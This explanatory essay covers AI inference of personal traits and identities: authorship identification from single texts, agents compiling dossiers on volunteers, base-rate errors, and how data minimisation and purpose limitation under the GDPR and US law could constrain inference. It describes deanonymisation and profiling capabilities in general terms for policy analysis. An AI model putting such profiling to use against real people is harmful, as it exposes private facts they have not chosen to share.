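Models from late 2026 can sometimes name an author from a single text. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave models one piece of writing and asked who wrote it, with no web access, list of candidates or other writing samples. Their largest test used 15,136 anonymous reviews of papers submitted to ICML, a machine-learning conference, in 2020. Neither the reviews nor the reviewers' names had ever been public, so the models could not have memorised the answers.

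Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, named the right reviewer in 55% of cases. Claude Opus 5.5 did so in 49%, Google's Gemini 4 Argon in 38%, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol in 22% and the open model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in 5%. On recent Reddit comments, Fable 5.2 gave the right username 31% of the time. Its success rate varied widely between forums and was 79% in one about the programming language C++ but 13% in one where people ask anthropologists questions.

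An attacker can do better than the model's average accuracy by using only the answers with higher confidence scores. On the texts that had appeared in public, Fable 5.2 gave a confidence of at least 25% for about a quarter of its answers, and 87% of those were right.

This result is consistent with the film test, even though one comment is very little data, because the model also has whatever it learned about the author in training. Fable 5.2's success rate rose from 31% to 69% when Desai and colleagues looked only at people who had posted on Reddit more than 500 times in the past year. Opus 5.5 named none of the Reddit users who had no earlier activity in the forum. It also failed to name the writer of any of the 91 stories by authors unfamiliar to it, but it named the writer of 92% of the stories by authors it described as very familiar. In the notation of the data-processing inequality,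 *X* is a single text, and most of the information about the author is in *K*, the model's prior knowledge.

Deleting old posts keeps them out of the training data for future models, but existing models have already learned from them. Having an AI rewrite a text before publication only partly hid the author's identity, because the subject matter still pointed to them. A person who has published little under any name is much safer from being identified, at least until a model trains on more of their writing.

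### Better models and cheaper investigations

These results reflect both greater capability, where a newer system infers more from the same data, and lower cost, where it infers what an older system or a human could, but for less money.

Some of the gains are clearly in capability. Fable 5.2 identified nearly twice as many Reddit comments as Opus 5.5, released less than two months earlier, when both models read the same comments. Extra computing time also helped. For Reddit users whom Fable 5.2 rated only a little familiar, raising its reasoning effort from minimum to maximum increased its accuracy from 8% to 38%. For users it rated very familiar, the same change made almost no difference (88% and 89%), presumably because there was little left to work out.

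*From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (Ko, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) returned to the Netflix data. In the version of the task with the fewest ratings, AI agents identified 79.2% of people, compared with 56.0% for a classical matching method. Old data sets that seemed reasonably safe when released can therefore become less safe without anyone adding a record.

Models also expose people by making investigation cheaper. Lermen and colleagues say their models mostly used signals that a skilled investigator would also recognise, so the expense of finding and connecting those signals had protected most people. In US law, this protection is called "practical obscurity". The EU's Court of Justice relied on a similar idea in 2014, when it ordered Google to delist a 1998 newspaper notice about a man's debt, even though the notice was public.

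*AI Agents Enable Mass Profiling* (Paleka, Lermen and colleagues, 2026) compares the cost of profiling people with AI agents and with professional investigators. Both answered intrusive questions about consenting volunteers, using only sources that anyone can query online. The agents matched the investigators at an eighteenth of the cost. A Chinese press report, 爱范儿's *AI 已经能开盒所有人* (2026), puts the cost at $16 for the agents and nearly $300 for the investigators.

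Paleka and colleagues also had an agent write full dossiers on volunteers. In one it worked out a home address from the letters and digits in a family's email domain. In another it compared the dates of two relationships and revealed an affair that the volunteer had thought well hidden. According to 爱范儿, the agent investigated about 140 people, and the 89 who read their whole dossier gave it an average of 8.2 out of 10 for accuracy. More than a quarter thought the contents could seriously harm them or someone close to them. These readers could judge accuracy better than most because they knew the truth about themselves, but they had agreed to the investigation and may have had less to hide than people who would refuse.

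The dossiers cost about $100 each, and the volunteers' median estimate was that a person would need 30 hours to produce one. At those rates, profiling every resident of a town of 10,000 people would cost about $1 million. The same work would take human investigators about 300,000 hours, equivalent to about 150 people working full time for a year.

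## Where inference falls short of collected data

Results like these have led some privacy scholars to suppose that AI can infer almost any fact about a person from almost any data. Engelmann and Nissenbaum call this belief "everything from everything" in *Countering Privacy Nihilism* (2025). They use "privacy nihilism" for the conclusion that the law should therefore stop treating sensitive data differently from other data. They cite, among others, an earlier article by Solove, as well as Paul Ohm and Scott Peppet, who considered the idea that "every fact about an individual reveals every other fact about that individual".

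Engelmann and Nissenbaum reply that many of the most striking demonstrations inferred something much simpler than their makers claimed.

### Photo colours and footsteps

Their main criticism is conceptual overfitting, which means forcing a complex trait onto data that has little to do with it. Their example is a 2017 study in which Andrew Reece and Christopher Danforth paid online workers to fill in a standard depression questionnaire and sorted them by score into "depressed" and "healthy". Reece and Danforth then trained a model to tell the groups apart by the colours of the photos the workers had posted on Instagram, and reported that it had found markers of depression. A clinician would treat the questionnaire as one piece of evidence, alongside an interview, a medical history and a physical examination, so at best the model learned which colours go with a questionnaire score.

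Proxy hopping adds another inference, and mistakes can build up from one to the next. A 2016 study used data from a phone's accelerometer, which detects motion, to infer how people were moving, such as walking. It then inferred their emotions, which they had reported in a questionnaire, from the type of movement. If each inference were right 80% of the time and the mistakes were unrelated, both would be right only 64% of the time.

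This is a good reason to distrust a high accuracy score for an emotion or a mental illness, because the score depends on what the researchers accepted as the right answer. The correlation could still be useful. Reece and Danforth suggested using theirs for early screening, and a screening tool can help without capturing every aspect of depression. Engelmann and Nissenbaum warn that such correlations may not hold in new settings, but they base this on the method, not on a failed attempt to repeat the result.

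The argument is much weaker for facts that somebody can check. Lermen and colleagues, for example, could count how often their agent matched a pseudonymous account to the right person. A home address, a job or a pregnancy can be checked too. Critics of data categories also don't need everything to be inferable. Their case holds for any sensitive fact that a company can estimate well enough to use, but only for those.

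### Personality and opinions

Psychological traits are hard to infer even for current models. In *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour*, Ye, Huo and colleagues (2026) had models estimate traits such as anxiety and extraversion from people's writing, then compared the estimates with questionnaires the same people had completed. They measured agreement by correlation, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 means a perfect one. General models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, averaged between 0.32 and 0.35, and a model the researchers had trained for the task reached 0.39. Even that model accounted for only about 15% of the differences in people's questionnaire scores (the square of the correlation). Questionnaires are also imperfect measures, so no model could reach 1.

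Other tests had similar results. *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?* (2025) reports a maximum correlation of 0.27 from 555 interviews. In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026) asked older models, including GPT-4, to answer a personality questionnaire as a particular Facebook user would. Giving the models the user's posts did not consistently improve the answers, and the models did best on people with middling scores. Such models would therefore be less reliable for an employer trying to identify unusually anxious applicants.

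A digital twin is a model meant to answer questions as a particular person would. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) built twins from people's answers to more than 500 questions, which took each person nearly two and a half hours to complete. They then asked both the people and their twins new questions covering 164 outcomes. Accuracy in the table measures how close a twin's answer is to the person's, so a twin that answers 6 on a seven-point scale when the person answers 5 scores 0.83.

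| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation with the person's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random answers) | 0.629 | 0.00 |
| Nothing (the model's usual answers) | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| More than 500 answers, including those facts | 0.748 | 0.20 |

The extra answers helped the twins rank people but barely brought the twins' answers closer to the people's own. A company restricted to the 14 facts would have lost little accuracy, so under data minimisation it could hardly claim to need the rest. But a person who kept the other answers private would have gained little protection, because the model was nearly as accurate without them.

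Peng and colleagues got no better results overall from GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro, though newer models may do better. *BehaviorBench* (2026) is more favourable, reporting that leading general-purpose models "excel" at predicting individuals but still have substantial room for improvement.

### When few people have the trait

When a trait is rare, even a good model's positive results are mostly false alarms. If 1% of a million people have a trait, and a model is right about 90% of those who have it and 90% of those who don't, it will flag 9,000 people correctly and 99,000 wrongly.

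| | Have the trait | Do not have it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 9,000 | 99,000 | 108,000 |
| Not flagged | 1,000 | 891,000 | 892,000 |
| Total | 10,000 | 990,000 | 1,000,000 |

The model's recall is 90%, but its precision is 8.3%, because only 9,000 of the 108,000 people it flags have the trait. Answering "no" for everybody would be right 99% of the time, so 90% accuracy is very little evidence that the model can tell who has the trait. For half of its flags to be correct, the model could wrongly flag only about 0.9% of the people without the trait, instead of 10%.

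The organisation could also test the flagged people again. A second test with the same error rates would leave 8,100 correct flags and 9,900 false ones, raising precision to 45%, but only if its mistakes were unrelated to those of the first. Two tests that use the same purchases or posts will often make the same mistakes, so the organisation would probably need a new kind of data, which an input-side control can stop it from getting.

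### Predicting what people will do

Insurers, courts and child protection agencies often want to predict what somebody will do. The Fragile Families Challenge of 2017 tested how well researchers could do this. Its 160 teams used data on more than 4,000 American families, collected from a child's birth to age nine, to predict six outcomes at age fifteen. These included school grades and whether the household had suffered material hardship, as *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) recounts. Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues (2020) reported in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* that the best predictions were not very accurate and were only slightly better than those of a simple benchmark that used four variables.

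The six outcomes might have been an unlucky choice, so *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds* (Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) used the same survey to predict 484, training up to 15,160 models for each. The median R² was 0.03, where 1 means perfect predictions and 0 means predictions no better than giving everyone the average. For 31% of outcomes, R² was zero or below. A few outcomes were much easier to predict, such as whether the parents were married (0.63), the child's height (0.62) and household income (0.53). The child's sex and height at age nine alone predicted height nearly as well as the best model did.

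Cantrell and colleagues used standard methods on data from 2,121 families, and they note that newer methods or larger datasets might do better. They were also predicting six years ahead. For *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks* (2024), Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues interviewed 40 families to find out why such predictions fail. Citing that work, Cantrell and colleagues explain that over a longer period small differences can grow and unforeseen events can intervene. Something a person is already keeping secret may be much easier to infer than their grades six years from now.

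A Dutch contest tested whether other data can replace a missing answer. *Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register data* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) describes how 147 researchers tried to predict who would have a child between 2021 and 2023. Some used government registers of the work, income, housing and family ties of about 6 million people. The best of their models identified 64% of the people who had a child, but only 55% of its positive predictions were right. Overall, 15% of people had a child.

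Other entries used a survey in which the outcome was known for only 1,382 people. The best of these models did at least as well as the register model, even after the organisers adjusted for the survey's higher base rate. The survey had asked people whether they intended to have a child, and a model that used only this answer did at least as well as 62% of the survey entries. When the organisers removed the answer and retrained two strong models, performance fell substantially. A rule against asking this question would therefore have removed information that the models could not replace using the other variables.

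That result might not hold for a company with different data. The registers did not include prescriptions, healthcare costs or purchases. Target was also looking for pregnancies that had already begun, while the contest included children not yet conceived. Simulations of chance in conception and pregnancy suggested that a perfectly informed model could reach an F1 score of at least 0.88 on the register data, compared with 0.59 for the best entry, so better data or methods could close much of the gap. A fine-tuned language model scored 0.57, but the contest took place in 2024, and newer models might do better.

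### What data brokers sell

Data brokers compile and sell consumer profiles that often get even simple facts wrong. Nico Neumann, Catherine Tucker and Timothy Whitfield tested profiles of age, gender and interests such as travel. The publisher's summary, INFORMS's *Researchers Lift the Curtain Behind the Black Box of Data Broker Records*, describes the profiling as less reliable than many assume. Tucker has since said that age and gender are the details brokers' customers want most and the ones most likely to be wrong. A follow-up study found no correlation between the data's price and its accuracy, according to MIT IDE's *MIT professor sheds light on how data deserts, inaccuracy, and inequality skew digital profiles*.

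The errors are more common for some groups than for others. Kaplan, Mislove and Sapiezynski (2022), in *Measuring Biases in a Data Broker's Coverage*, checked the records that Experian, a large data broker, held on adults in North Carolina. Young people, ethnic minorities and people in poorer areas were less likely to have a record, and the records they did have were more likely to contain errors.

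Files can therefore be wrong even about facts that are easy to check, because nobody checks them. The trade publication Digiday reports an extreme case in which one vendor had labelled 84% of users as both male and female. These audits show what brokers have been willing to sell, and current models could probably infer more.

### Why weak inferences still matter

Digiday also quotes Matt Rosenberg, then an advertising technology executive, on why vendors accept such errors. A vendor can offer a list of 300,000 people with 95% confidence that they belong to a group, or a list of 30 million with 60% confidence. If those confidence levels are accurate, 285,000 people on the first list belong to the group. The second list has 18 million who belong and 12 million who don't. Advertisers want to reach many people, so the second list may sell better.

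Like Target's coupons, adverts aimed at people with the 1% trait could be profitable despite the errors. Suppose an advert costs 5 cents to send and earns $1 from each person with the trait. Sending it to all million people would cost $50,000 and earn $10,000. Sending it only to the 108,000 flagged people would cost $5,400 and earn $9,000, even though more than nine in ten of them don't have the trait. In practice, targeting data also costs money, and Tucker and her colleagues found it was often not worth the price except for more expensive adverts.

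An employer that used the same list to reject applicants would turn away 99,000 people for a trait they do not have. Jordan Abbott, chief privacy officer of the data broker Acxiom, told The Record that the company's inferences are "informed guesses". Abbott worries more about their use in health and financial decisions than in advertising. In the same article, Justin Sherman, an expert on data brokers, says that insurers regularly buy personal data to help set prices.

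To correct a company's wrong inference, a person may also have to disclose what she was trying to keep private. She can correct a false pregnancy score, for example, only by telling the company that she is not pregnant. A company that tries to reduce such errors in general will probably want more data about everyone. Even when an inference is too inaccurate to rely on, its inaccuracy is a poor reason to leave it unregulated.

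### Judging information by its context

Engelmann and Nissenbaum accept that AI still undermines rules that depend only on the type of data. Moving a type from the public category to the private one, as the United States did with Social Security numbers, helps only until models find another way to infer the same thing. They propose instead to use contextual integrity, a theory that Nissenbaum introduced in 2004. It holds that privacy means appropriate flows of information, and it describes each flow by five features:

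- the person the information is about
- the sender
- the recipient
- the type of information
- the conditions under which it passes, such as consent or confidentiality

A flow of information is legitimate if it serves the purposes and values of its setting, such as healthcare or education. A doctor may share a patient's diagnosis with a specialist for treatment, but sharing it with an employer would usually be a violation. The US health privacy law, HIPAA, already partly follows this approach by specifying who may receive health information and what they may do with it. Companies that defend their practices by saying they collect only "publicly available" data rely only on the type of data.

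The theory fits the lotion purchase fairly well. A customer shares purchase details to complete a sale, and a rule could forbid passing them to marketing analysts or an insurer without deciding whether lotion counts as health data. The theory is harder to apply when a company holds data properly and draws the inference itself. Engelmann and Nissenbaum admit that appropriate flows can still lead to inappropriate ones through inference, so a rule would also have to limit what the recipient does with the data.

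People would also have to agree on what a setting is for. That is fairly easy for a hospital or a law firm, whose professional duties are old and well known. But a retailer could argue that predicting what its customers will want next is an ordinary part of running a shop.

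## Data minimisation and what it takes away from a model

Data minimisation limits an organisation to the data its purpose needs, so how much data the duty removes depends largely on how broad the purpose is. A retailer whose purposes include predicting what customers will want, for example, has a reason to keep every receipt. Article 5 of the GDPR requires personal data to be adequate, relevant and "limited to what is necessary" for the purposes of the processing. Adequacy sets a minimum, since a lender with too little data may treat applicants unfairly. Relevance excludes data with no bearing on the purpose. Necessity is the strictest condition, because relevant data can still exceed what the purpose needs.

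### The necessity test

*Reconciling AI with the Data Minimization Principle*, by the Centre for Information Policy Leadership (CIPL, 2025), breaks the necessity test into steps for companies that build AI systems. A company defines its purpose and how it will measure success, considers less intrusive methods, and checks how a smaller dataset would affect the results. It then limits how long it keeps the data and makes someone responsible for reviewing these choices. CIPL is a think tank within the law firm Hunton, which helps to fund it along with more than 85 member companies.

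These steps leave the choice of purpose to the company. Suppose Target applied them to the lotion purchase. If the purpose were handling refunds, Target would need the receipt for a few weeks, and the customer's estimated salary would clearly fail the test. If it were predicting what each customer will buy next, Target could justify keeping the whole purchase history, because its predictions would get worse without it.

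Regulators can enforce data minimisation more easily when the purpose is narrow. CIPL describes how the CNIL, France's data protection authority, turned down a pharmaceutical company that wanted the records of every active patient at the medical centres taking part in a prostate cancer research project. Most of those patients did not have the disease, so the CNIL considered the request disproportionate. A regulator would find it much harder to say which records a company doesn't need if the stated purpose were "improving our services".

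In *Schrems v Meta* (C-446/21), decided in October 2024, the EU's Court of Justice limited data collection even for a broad commercial purpose. The Austrian privacy campaigner Max Schrems had objected to how Facebook chose his adverts. He had not stated his sexual orientation on his profile, but he regularly received adverts aimed at gay men, which Meta had selected by analysing interests. The court ruled that data minimisation forbids a social network to aggregate and analyse all the personal data it obtains, on and off its platform, for targeted advertising "without restriction as to time and without distinction as to type of data". It also ruled that a public remark Schrems had made about his orientation did not entitle Meta to use other data about it from partner apps and websites.

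The court accepted that a company collecting data for advertising could still hold too much of it for that purpose. But it did not say how many months a company may keep data or which types it must leave out. Meta could therefore keep less data, for less time, and still draw inferences from it.

US state laws differ in who defines the purpose of data collection. CIPL lists sixteen states, including Virginia and Texas, that limit collection to what is reasonably necessary for the purposes a company has disclosed to the consumer. A company in those states can justify collecting more by disclosing a broader purpose in its privacy notice. Under Maryland's Online Data Privacy Act of 2024, as CIPL describes it, a company may collect only what is reasonably necessary and proportionate to provide the particular product or service the consumer asked for. Congress and other states had considered and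 rejected this stricter standard by the time CIPL wrote in December 2025.

A shop in Maryland would struggle to argue that it needs a profile of a customer to sell her the lotion she requested. However, the shop could offer a loyalty scheme with personalised coupons, and a customer who joined would have requested those too. An online shop must record her order and address to deliver the lotion. If it estimates something about her from those records, it collects no further data, so a limit on collection alone would not prevent the estimate.

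### Cutting fields, detail and records

Engineers can minimise data in several ways. *SoK* (Staab, Jovanović and colleagues, 2025), a review of the field, sorts these methods by what they remove. The table applies the main ones to a shop's records.

| Cut | Example | Likely effect on inference |
|---|---|---|
| Drop a field | Do not store customers' ages | Small if other fields predict age |
| Coarsen a value | Store an age band instead of a birth date | Hides fine differences and makes records harder to match |
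| Add noise | Shift each purchase date by a few days | Blurs timing but leaves the products visible |
| Drop records | Train on one customer in ten | Protects the customers left out if the shop keeps no other data on them |

Staab and colleagues describe counting the fields an attacker can see as a naive measure of privacy risk, because the count ignores correlations between fields. A better measure is how well attacks on the reduced data can reconstruct the missing values or find a particular person's record.

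Ganesh, Tran and colleagues, in *The Data Minimization Principle in Machine Learning*, ran both attacks in 2024. They first turned the legal test into an optimisation problem, which is to remove as many entries from a table as possible while keeping

error after the cuts − error with the full table ≤ α,

where α is the loss of performance that the organisation will accept. One of their datasets came from a bank's telephone marketing campaign and covered 11,162 customers. If accuracy could fall by 2%, the best algorithm needed only 18.75% of the entries. If it could fall by 5%, the algorithm needed only 6.25%. The amount of "necessary" data therefore fell by two thirds when the permitted loss rose by three percentage points. The GDPR does not give a value for α, and a company following CIPL's steps would choose its own measure of success.

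Ganesh and colleagues then ran one algorithm five times on the bank data, keeping a quarter of the entries each time. The five models were almost equally accurate, at around 76%, but no two of the reduced datasets overlapped by more than 25.5%, roughly what two random selections would share. Hardly any single entry was necessary, because a different set would have worked about as well. CIPL defends large datasets on the condition that each data point serves a necessary purpose, which is hard to meet when so many entries are replaceable.

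The reduced datasets also protected people less than their size suggested. The researchers reconstructed missing values by predicting them from the remaining entries, using correlations learned from separate data. The risk of reconstruction remained significant even for the smallest datasets. The researchers also simulated an attacker who tried to re-identify people by taking a complete original record and looking for the closest match. With 1,797 images of handwritten digits, the attacker almost always ranked the right image first for most methods, even when only about a fifth of the data remained.

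Dropping the same fields for everyone did little to prevent re-identification, because the remaining fields could still single people out. Dropping whole records at random worked much better, since an attacker cannot find a record that has been removed. This lowers the average risk by protecting the people whose records were dropped but, as Staab and colleagues point out, it leaves everyone else exposed.

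The re-identification test assumed a strong attacker who already had the complete record. The gap between size and risk was also smaller for the bank data than for the digits. Part of the problem was that the algorithms' original target left out privacy. When Ganesh and colleagues made the algorithms account for each field's privacy, both risks fell for the same permitted loss of accuracy. These cuts mainly protect customers if somebody later steals the reduced data, because the bank had already collected everything and used the full table to decide what to delete.

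### Asking each person for less

An organisation can avoid collecting some of the data in the first place by asking each person only for what their own decision requires. Tran and Fioretto, in *Data Minimization at Inference Time*, illustrate this with a loan model, in which every value lies between −1 and 1. The model approves the loan if

Job − 0.5 × Location + 0.5 × Income ≥ 0.

The lender already knows each applicant's job score. For an applicant with a score of 1, the worst possible total is 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, so the lender can approve the loan without asking anything else. For an applicant with a score of −0.9, the total could be anywhere from −1.9 to 0.1, so the lender must ask another question. If the applicant's location score is 1, the best possible total is −0.9 − 0.5 + 0.5 = −0.9, so the lender can refuse without learning the applicant's income.

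In general, the lender can stop asking once

Pr[*f*(*x*_R, *X*_U) = *y*] ≥ 1 − δ,

where *x*_R is what the applicant has revealed, *X*_U is everything still unrevealed, *y* is the likeliest decision and δ is the accepted risk that the full data would have led to a different one. When δ is zero, the missing values cannot change the result, and the lender does not have to guess them. When δ is above zero, the lender relies on how probable different incomes and locations are, so it collects less by inferring more.

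Tran and Fioretto report that people could sometimes disclose as little as 10% of their information without any loss of accuracy. In a credit dataset, many people did not have to disclose any features that the researchers treated as sensitive. The lender does hold less data as a result, although it might still estimate an applicant's income from other records. The method also needs a fixed decision, because a lender that wants a general profile for selling future products has no point at which to stop asking questions.

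### Rewriting a prompt before sending it

People who use chatbots often include personal details that the model does not need. Zhou, Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Operationalizing Data Minimization for Privacy-Preserving LLM Prompting*, measured how much of this detail a user could remove. For each prompt, their software started from the most heavily edited version and put details back until the model's answer was good enough. It could remove each detail, replace it with something vaguer (such as "a city in the U.S." for New York) or keep it.

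| Model receiving the prompt | Removed | Made vaguer | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7% | 8.6% | 5.7% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model | 19.3% | 11.0% | 69.7% |

These figures are for real, open-ended prompts, and another model judged whether the answers had become worse. A stronger model could do the same job with much less personal data, so a company using one should find it harder to argue that it needs the rest. Better models therefore strengthen the necessity test in one way, even though they also infer more from the data that remains.

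Zhou and colleagues had two other models, Llama 3.1 70B and Gemini 1.5 Flash, try to recover the removed details from the edited text, and reported that the models could recover little. Both models are now old, and current ones might recover more. The software also edited only details that GPT-4o had recognised as personal, so it could have left indirect clues, like the writing style that gave people away in the chat-log study.

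The search is also better suited to research than to everyday use. It compares each answer with the answer to the original prompt, so the model has to receive the details the user wants to hide. An ordinary user would need a program that could choose the edits before sending anything. When the researchers asked language models to choose the edits directly, the models tended to make details vaguer where they could have removed them, which left more information in the prompt than necessary.

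### Estimating age instead of checking documents

Data minimisation can also encourage inference. Identity documents contain much more than most services need, and regulators sometimes object to requests for them. The Law Society of Ireland's *Lessons to learn* describes how Ireland's regulator found that Groupon, a discount website, had broken the GDPR by demanding ID before answering a person's data protection requests. A platform that must keep children away from certain material can avoid collecting most identity documents by estimating age from faces or behaviour.

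Suppose, using invented figures, that a site has a million adult users and asks for a document only when its model flags a user as possibly under 18. If the model wrongly flags 5% of them, the site collects 50,000 documents instead of a million. But it also infers the age of all million users, including the 50,000 who still have to hand over a document.

Whether estimating age is less intrusive than asking for ID depends on what data the estimate uses and what the site keeps. If a phone analyses a selfie, deletes it and sends only "over 18", the site learns almost nothing else. Estimating age from behaviour requires a record of what people watch or write, and in the chat-log study, age took more data to infer than any other trait. A platform using this method could cite minimisation as a reason not to ask for ID, but it would also have a new reason to keep everyone's history.

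Regulators generally accept age estimation, with conditions. In January 2025 Ofcom, Britain's online safety regulator, listed facial age estimation among the methods that could be "highly effective" at keeping children away from pornography. The European Commission's more cautious guidelines from July 2025 recommend verifying age for high-risk services such as pornography and gambling, and estimating it mainly for lower-risk ones. Australia's ban on social media accounts for under-16s, in force since December 2025, forbids platforms from making government ID the only way to prove age, which makes estimation an obvious alternative.

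In February 2025 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection regulators, said that age checks should not give companies extra ways to identify, locate, profile or track people. According to Hayes Solicitors' *EDPB 2025 Report Signals Shift Toward Simpler GDPR Compliance*, the board's aim for 2026 is to protect children while avoiding "generalised identification or surveillance". Asking everybody for ID, or monitoring everybody's behaviour to estimate their ages, would conflict with that aim.

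### Flexible or firm limits for AI

CIPL wants regulators to interpret data minimisation flexibly for AI. It argues that developers of general-purpose models need large, varied datasets and often cannot know in advance which data will be useful. They may also need sensitive data to find and correct bias, since a company can hardly check whether a hiring model treats women worse without knowing which applicants are women. The data protection authorities of Hamburg and Schleswig-Holstein agree that using large datasets to reduce harmful bias does not violate the principle.

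The argument about bias concerns a specific purpose, and a company can test how much data that purpose needs. CIPL's argument about usefulness is much broader. If a company may keep data because it might turn out to be valuable, the necessity test excludes very little. CIPL itself reports that the UK's data protection regulator does not consider possible future usefulness a sufficient reason to keep data, and that the EU's data protection supervisor says more data does not automatically make AI perform better.

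Privacy advocates such as the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a US group, favour firm limits tied to what the consumer asked for. They argue that a test based on disclosed purposes lets companies set their own limits in notices that few people read. A firm limit would probably prevent some useful models, while a flexible one leaves the people in the data to bear the risk of unforeseen later uses. The results from Ganesh and colleagues support the advocates' position for narrow tasks, where a company may need only a small part of its data. The results provide much less evidence about general-purpose models, which can infer the widest range of traits and have no single task for judging which data is necessary.

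European regulators have mostly responded with practical measures. The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), a draft for public consultation, suggest that developers set precise collection criteria, filter out certain categories of data, exclude some websites and use synthetic data where they can. These measures would have very different effects on inference. A filter for text that looks like a phone number leaves the author's style and subject matter in place, whereas excluding a health forum removes everything its users wrote there, including the posts from which a model might learn to recognise them.

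Much of the practical work falls to Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC), because many large technology companies have their European headquarters there. The DPC's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) describes its supervision as voluntary and separate from formal inquiries. The aim is to influence a product's design before the company starts processing data. The DPC (2026) says it dealt with about 180 AI products and services between 2021 and 2025 and secured "significant improvements" in data minimisation, among other areas, though it is assessing its own work. Most of these engagements ended in recommendations. Woollacott (2026), in *Ireland's DPC reports a 'significant' increase in AI-related engagements*, identifies transparency and the legal basis for training as the DPC's two main concerns.

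Such supervision led LinkedIn to change its plan to train AI on its members' data. According to Open Legal Blog Archive's *DPC statement on LinkedIn AI training* (2025), LinkedIn reduced the range of personal data it would use, excluded users under 18 and added filters for sensitive information. Excluding under-18s removes whole records, but the filters may leave ordinary data from which a model could infer the same sensitive facts. McCann FitzGerald's *DPC Annual Report 2025* notes that Meta also had to add minimisation measures, and that the DPC had not found either company's processing compliant.

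The Data Protection Commission (DPC) secured a much broader restriction on 4 December 2026. AI agents can now connect to a user's email and direct messages, and several companies had planned to train models on what their agents found there. The DPC announced in *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools* (2026) that the companies had agreed not to train on private communications. This protects a whole source of data, including messages from people who have never used an agent. But the commitment covers only training, so an agent that can read somebody's mailbox still has the cues it needs to infer things about the people who write to them.

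### How much each cut changes the inference

Cutting the number of customers in a training set usually changes little, but cutting the data about each person can change a lot, as in the Reddit film test.

The earlier Bayes' rule example, with a 2% base rate and five independent cues that each triple the odds, allows a rough comparison of other cuts in data. Suppose a customer with no other recorded cues buys one of five telltale products each month for five months.

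| What the shop does | Cues it can combine | Probability of the trait |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps everything | 5 | 83.2% |
| Deletes a field that duplicates one of the cues | 5 | 83.2% |
| Deletes purchases after two months | 2 | 15.5% |
| Does not link one purchase to the next | 1 | 5.8% |

Deleting the duplicate field has no effect, but limits on retention and on linking purchases have a large one. The court's objection in *Schrems v Meta* to aggregating data without restriction or time limit therefore matters more for inference than a ban on one type of data would.

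However, the retention limit works only if it also covers inferred data. The shop could update the customer's score every month, keep the score and delete the receipts. Since each new cue multiplies the previous odds by three, the score would still reach 83.2% in the fifth month. Article 5 of the GDPR applies to that score if it counts as personal data. It is less clear that Maryland's limit on collection applies to a number the shop worked out itself.

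## Purpose limitation for data and for trained models

Purpose limitation applies more directly than a limit on collection to a score that a shop calculates from a customer's receipts, because the calculation puts the receipts to a new use. The law can forbid that use even if the shop has good reason to keep every receipt.

In the earlier example with five monthly cues, suppose the shop has to keep its receipts for tax and refunds. Minimisation then lets all five cues stay in its files. If the law bars the marketing team from using them, the team has nothing to combine, and its best estimate stays at the base rate of 2%. This protection is less reliable than deletion because the receipts still exist and it depends on the shop obeying the rule.

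### The compatibility test

*Reviving Purpose Limitation and Data Minimisation in Data-Driven Systems* (2021) explains that purpose limitation can allow an organisation to use data for a new purpose if that purpose is close enough to the original one. The GDPR also allows reuse when the person consents or when certain laws permit it, and it treats research and statistics as compatible with the original purpose if the organisation adopts suitable safeguards. Otherwise, the organisation must weigh the five factors in Article 6(4) to decide whether the new purpose is compatible.

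Suppose a supermarket recorded purchases to run a loyalty scheme. It now wants to estimate which members have diabetes so it can send them offers.

| Factor | In favour of the plan | Against it |
|---|---|---|
| Link between the old and new purposes | Both involve discounts for members | Estimating an illness has little to do with awarding points |
| Context, including the relationship with the customer | Members know that the shop records what they buy | Few expect it to look for a disease |
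| Nature of the data | The records list groceries | The estimate concerns health |
| Possible consequences | Some members may welcome the offers | The post could reveal an illness to a member's family |
| Safeguards, such as encryption or pseudonyms | Analysts can work without names | The shop has to reconnect each score to a member to send the offer |

The GDPR does not say how much each factor counts, but the plan looks weak on most of them.

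In 2013, under the law that preceded the GDPR, the EU's data protection regulators considered a hypothetical store that predicted pregnancy from loyalty-card records. The store had told members only that it might use their data for marketing, including special offers. The regulators saw strong signs that this use was incompatible with the original purpose, mainly because the store kept its method secret and had not obtained informed consent. They were much less concerned about a garden shop that used purchase histories to time an offer for a new lawnmower. That shop had explained its methods and let members refuse profiling. Since both shops analysed purchases to send offers, the regulators' assessments depended largely on what customers knew and would expect, much as they would under contextual integrity.

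A supermarket could try to avoid the test by announcing from the start that it will estimate members' health. It would still need a legal ground for making those estimates, and "marketing purposes" would usually be too vague. But an honest notice could make the inference part of the original purpose.

Companies can also easily apply the test leniently. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier (2024), in *Updating Purpose Limitation for AI*, object that companies assess compatibility themselves, using criteria that are "somewhat insubstantial and arbitrary", and can skip the assessment if they obtain consent. Funta and Kohlenz, in *Purpose limitation and machine learning*, think the difficulties are especially serious for sales data, including purchase histories and loyalty schemes. The principle clearly covers the supermarket's plan, but it may have little effect unless a regulator checks the supermarket's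 reasoning.

### When a model outlives its data

Purpose limitation applies to personal data, but a company can delete the data it used to train a model and keep the model. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier illustrate the problem with an invented university hospital. To help improve treatment, psychiatric patients agree to let researchers use their voice recordings and medical records to train a model that predicts conditions such as depression from speech. The hospital then sells the model to an insurer, which runs it on recordings of people who phone to apply for a policy.

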